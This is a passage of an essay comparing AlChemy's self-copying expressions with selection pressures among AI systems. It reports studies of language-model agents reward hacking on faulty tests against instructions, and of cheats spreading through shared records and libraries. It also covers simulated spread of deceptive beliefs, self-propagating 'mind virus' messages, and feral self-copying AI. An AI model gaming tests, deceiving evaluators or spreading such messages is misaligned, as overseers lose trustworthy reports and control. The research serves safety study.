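If the parts of a system last only as long as something keeps making more of them, the parts that the system reproduces most can fill it, whether or not they do what its designer wanted. Copier takeover in AlChemy illustrates this, but it doesn't always happen. Many of the unrestricted runs by Mathis and colleagues stayed diverse.

No published work appears to apply AlChemy itself to the risks of AI or optimization, so the parallel is an interpretation. Vimal and colleagues come nearest, remarking that their results may bear on selection in software systems. *The artificial life lesson*, a newsletter essay, connects artificial life with reward hacking (earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring), but its examples are the later systems Tierra and Avida. The general idea has a longer history.

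### Earlier versions of the idea

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from around 1980, searched for useful heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat ran it overnight and sometimes removed errors or unpromising heuristics in the morning. One heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of useful heuristics to which it had contributed nothing, so EURISKO used it more often. It did not copy anything, as the identity function does, but it gained influence in a similar way.

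Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, describes a more dangerous outcome, in which strong optimization pressure on a system can turn it into an optimizer with goals of its own. The entry calls such an optimizer a daemon. Its main example is human beings. Natural selection favored genes that spread, and eventually produced brains that pursue other things. According to the entry, daemons cannot arise if the system under pressure is too limited to express general programs. The lambda calculus can express them, but the identity function is not a daemon because it neither searches for anything nor represents a goal.

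John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) tells a parable about gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error, like a ball rolling downhill. In the parable, a small bump separates the ball from a steep drop. The bump grows as the ball rolls, and the path narrows and flattens until the ball hardly descends. In Wentworth's account, bumps compete to steer the ball, and the search favors those that steer it best.

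A commenter brought up EURISKO but doubted that it was an example, betting that it would have stayed stuck with the self-crediting heuristic forever. The heuristic would then be only a local optimum, a state that no small change improves. Wentworth replied that the process matters most, in which an imperfect search sets off a second search where candidates compete. Another commenter argued that a self-reinforcing loop is not an optimizer, and that something should count as a demon only if it reinforces itself deliberately.

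An AlChemy copier is a self-reinforcing loop, not an optimizer. While several types compete for places in the reactor, they undergo a selection process like the one Wentworth describes, except that it has no original search to oppose. Once only the identity function is left, the competition ends, because its collisions with itself produce nothing new. The reactor is then as stuck as EURISKO in the reader's bet. "Local optimum" is not quite the right term for this state, since AlChemy has no score to optimize.

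### Testing the analogy

The lack of a score is also an objection to the analogy, because a copier in the plain reactor has no objective to subvert. However, the general claim requires only that the designer has a purpose. Fontana and Buss built AlChemy to study how organized systems arise, and copiers usually interfered with that. The trickster functions that Vimal and colleagues encountered are a better example of a subverted objective, because they multiplied by passing the amplifiers' tests.

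Gradient descent on a single neural network fits the analogy badly, because it adjusts numerical weights and no part of the network makes copies of itself that push other parts out. Perhaps patterns inside a network compete for influence over training, as the bumps do in the parable. Wentworth admits to not knowing what conditions this would require, and AlChemy provides no evidence about it. If the analogy applies to AI, it applies to populations of models and agents, because the copying happens outside the individual training run. Developers build new models from old ones and train them on the outputs of earlier models, and AI agents reuse one another's work.

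The copy ban has no close counterpart in AI, because AlChemy enforces it perfectly and from outside. The program compares each product with the two expressions that collided, and no expression can influence the comparison. People who oversee AI systems rarely have such an exact definition of what they want to forbid. Slowing copiers down often prevented takeover in AlChemy, as did partial restrictions in BFF, so an imperfect check might help in AI too. But AlChemy's partial ban rejected copies at random, so it slowed all copiers equally. A check that consistently missed certain copiers would not slow them, and they could still take over.

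The ban also forbids only direct copying, so the members of a Level 1 organization, such as K and L, still sustain one another. The ban is therefore a poor model of how to get rid of self-perpetuating structures, since it replaces one kind with another. The general claim still holds. With or without the ban, expressions last because the reactor keeps producing them, and nothing makes the survivors useful to anyone.

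### Selection among AI models

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated a population of AI models in which those with higher test scores are more likely to reproduce. The simulation contains no real AI models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers: an alignment signal, which determines how well the belief does on the test, and a value, which represents its real effect on the world. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. Offspring inherit their parents' beliefs, with random changes in some versions of the simulation.

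In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves centered on zero, with a correlation of ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then:

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25 percent if signal and value are unrelated (ρ = 0), about 10 percent if ρ is 0.8, and zero if ρ is 1. With ρ at zero, selection raised the share to about 35 percent, because a deceptive belief's high signal helps it spread and its harm doesn't affect reproduction.

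Eicher also tried several remedies. Making evaluators gradually better at recognizing value reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value when used alone. Combining both measures with random changes to beliefs worked best, reducing the deceptive share by about 9 percentage points from the baseline and leaving test scores almost unchanged.

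Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studies AI programs that design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. Harris calls this allocation the program's fitness. The population changes as follows:

y(t+1) = QF y(t)

Here y lists the abundance of each program, F multiplies each abundance by the program's fitness, and Q contains the probabilities that one program designs another. Average fitness need not increase, because a successful program may design poor successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Faithful copying allows the population to keep a good design once it has appeared.

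Selection also favors deception, along with real capability, if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. In this model, a program's fitness does not depend on which other programs are present, whereas a copier's success in AlChemy depends heavily on its partners.

### Cheating and ideas that spread between agents

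Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested real language models as agents that could read files, write code and run tests. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the designs and analyses in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed agents not to use tricks to get past the test and to report any task they could not complete. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. In most conditions, the record labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it did not.

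Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, with these main results:

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbor | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbor | 44% |

Each network began with one planted cheater. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. At least one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was not susceptible and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

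Vaid's results show imitation rather than replication, because the models' weights never changed and cheating agents did not create new agents or displace honest ones. In the first experiment, every cheater wrote original code, so a ban on exact copies would have caught none of them. Some of the effect did not require an example to imitate. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

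The habit also faded quickly. In one experiment, agents started a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

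Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. AlChemy discards the copies it rejects, but here the rejected code stayed visible. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would reduce cheating.

The experiment in Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, was closer to selection. An agent that had learned to cheat in training supplied example solutions to a second agent, whose solutions went to a third, and so on. Only solutions that passed a flawed test moved along the chain. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On tasks where honest solutions were scarce, cheating persisted in several chains after the original cheater left,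 and in some it increased.

In a Google DeepMind study, the system itself made the copies. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. Whenever a grading program accepted a proof, the system added it to a library that all the agents could study. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the grader. Most of the agents never cheated, but according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the exploit spread through the library and the group "solved" the other 34 problems within 27 minutes.

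Such cases can exaggerate the effect of contact between agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an incident in which agents found exploits on a message board. They were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

The closest match to an AlChemy copier is a piece of text that persuades an AI agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues created such messages in *Mind Viruses* (2026). In one setup, agents met in pairs and afterward lost all memory except the files they had saved. A message could last only if agents wrote it into their files and sent it to the next agent they met. If a carrier passes the message on with probability p at each meeting, it tends to spread when carriers meet more than 1/p other agents.

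Some messages kept spreading after they had lost most of their original content. For example, a call for AI rights turned into a more general promise that agents would take one another seriously. Papadopoulos and colleagues had wanted to spread a particular ideology, but the messages kept only what the agents were willing to repeat. When the researchers selected for messages that kept their content, the successful ones often included instructions to copy text word for word. Such a message resembles a self-copier, but it needs a cooperative agent to do the copying.

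Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no evidence of very successful mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

### Whether selection favors selfish AI

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will favor selfish AI systems. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI development meets all three, since systems differ and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments toward the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

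Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that these conditions do not determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets them too, but it has produced many gentle breeds because breeders prevent aggressive dogs from reproducing. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, the outcome depends on what they select for. This can remain true under market competition. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers and regulators demand safety. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to control, since it has more uses and its designers understand less about how it works.

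By this reasoning, the plain reactor is a poor guide to present-day AI, because nobody chooses which expressions it keeps. The amplifiers are closer to dog breeding, although their tests are imperfect and also let through some expressions that lack the intended property.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether a selfish AI might hide its motives from the people doing the selecting. They answer that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain, and that the trait would have to grow over many generations without designers effectively selecting against it. This is a good reply to the claim about selfishness, but it does not rule out other harmful traits. A trickster function has no motives, and in the models of Eicher and Harris, deception spreads simply because it improves a score or wins resources, without any system needing a selfish motive.

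Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favor self-preservation and dominance in AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision, if those systems varied and competed for resources over many generations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports on a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs the models on the captured hardware. Copying alone would not be enough for the evolution that Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they copy themselves without variation, and the identity function also copies itself without variation in a reactor that contains nothing else.
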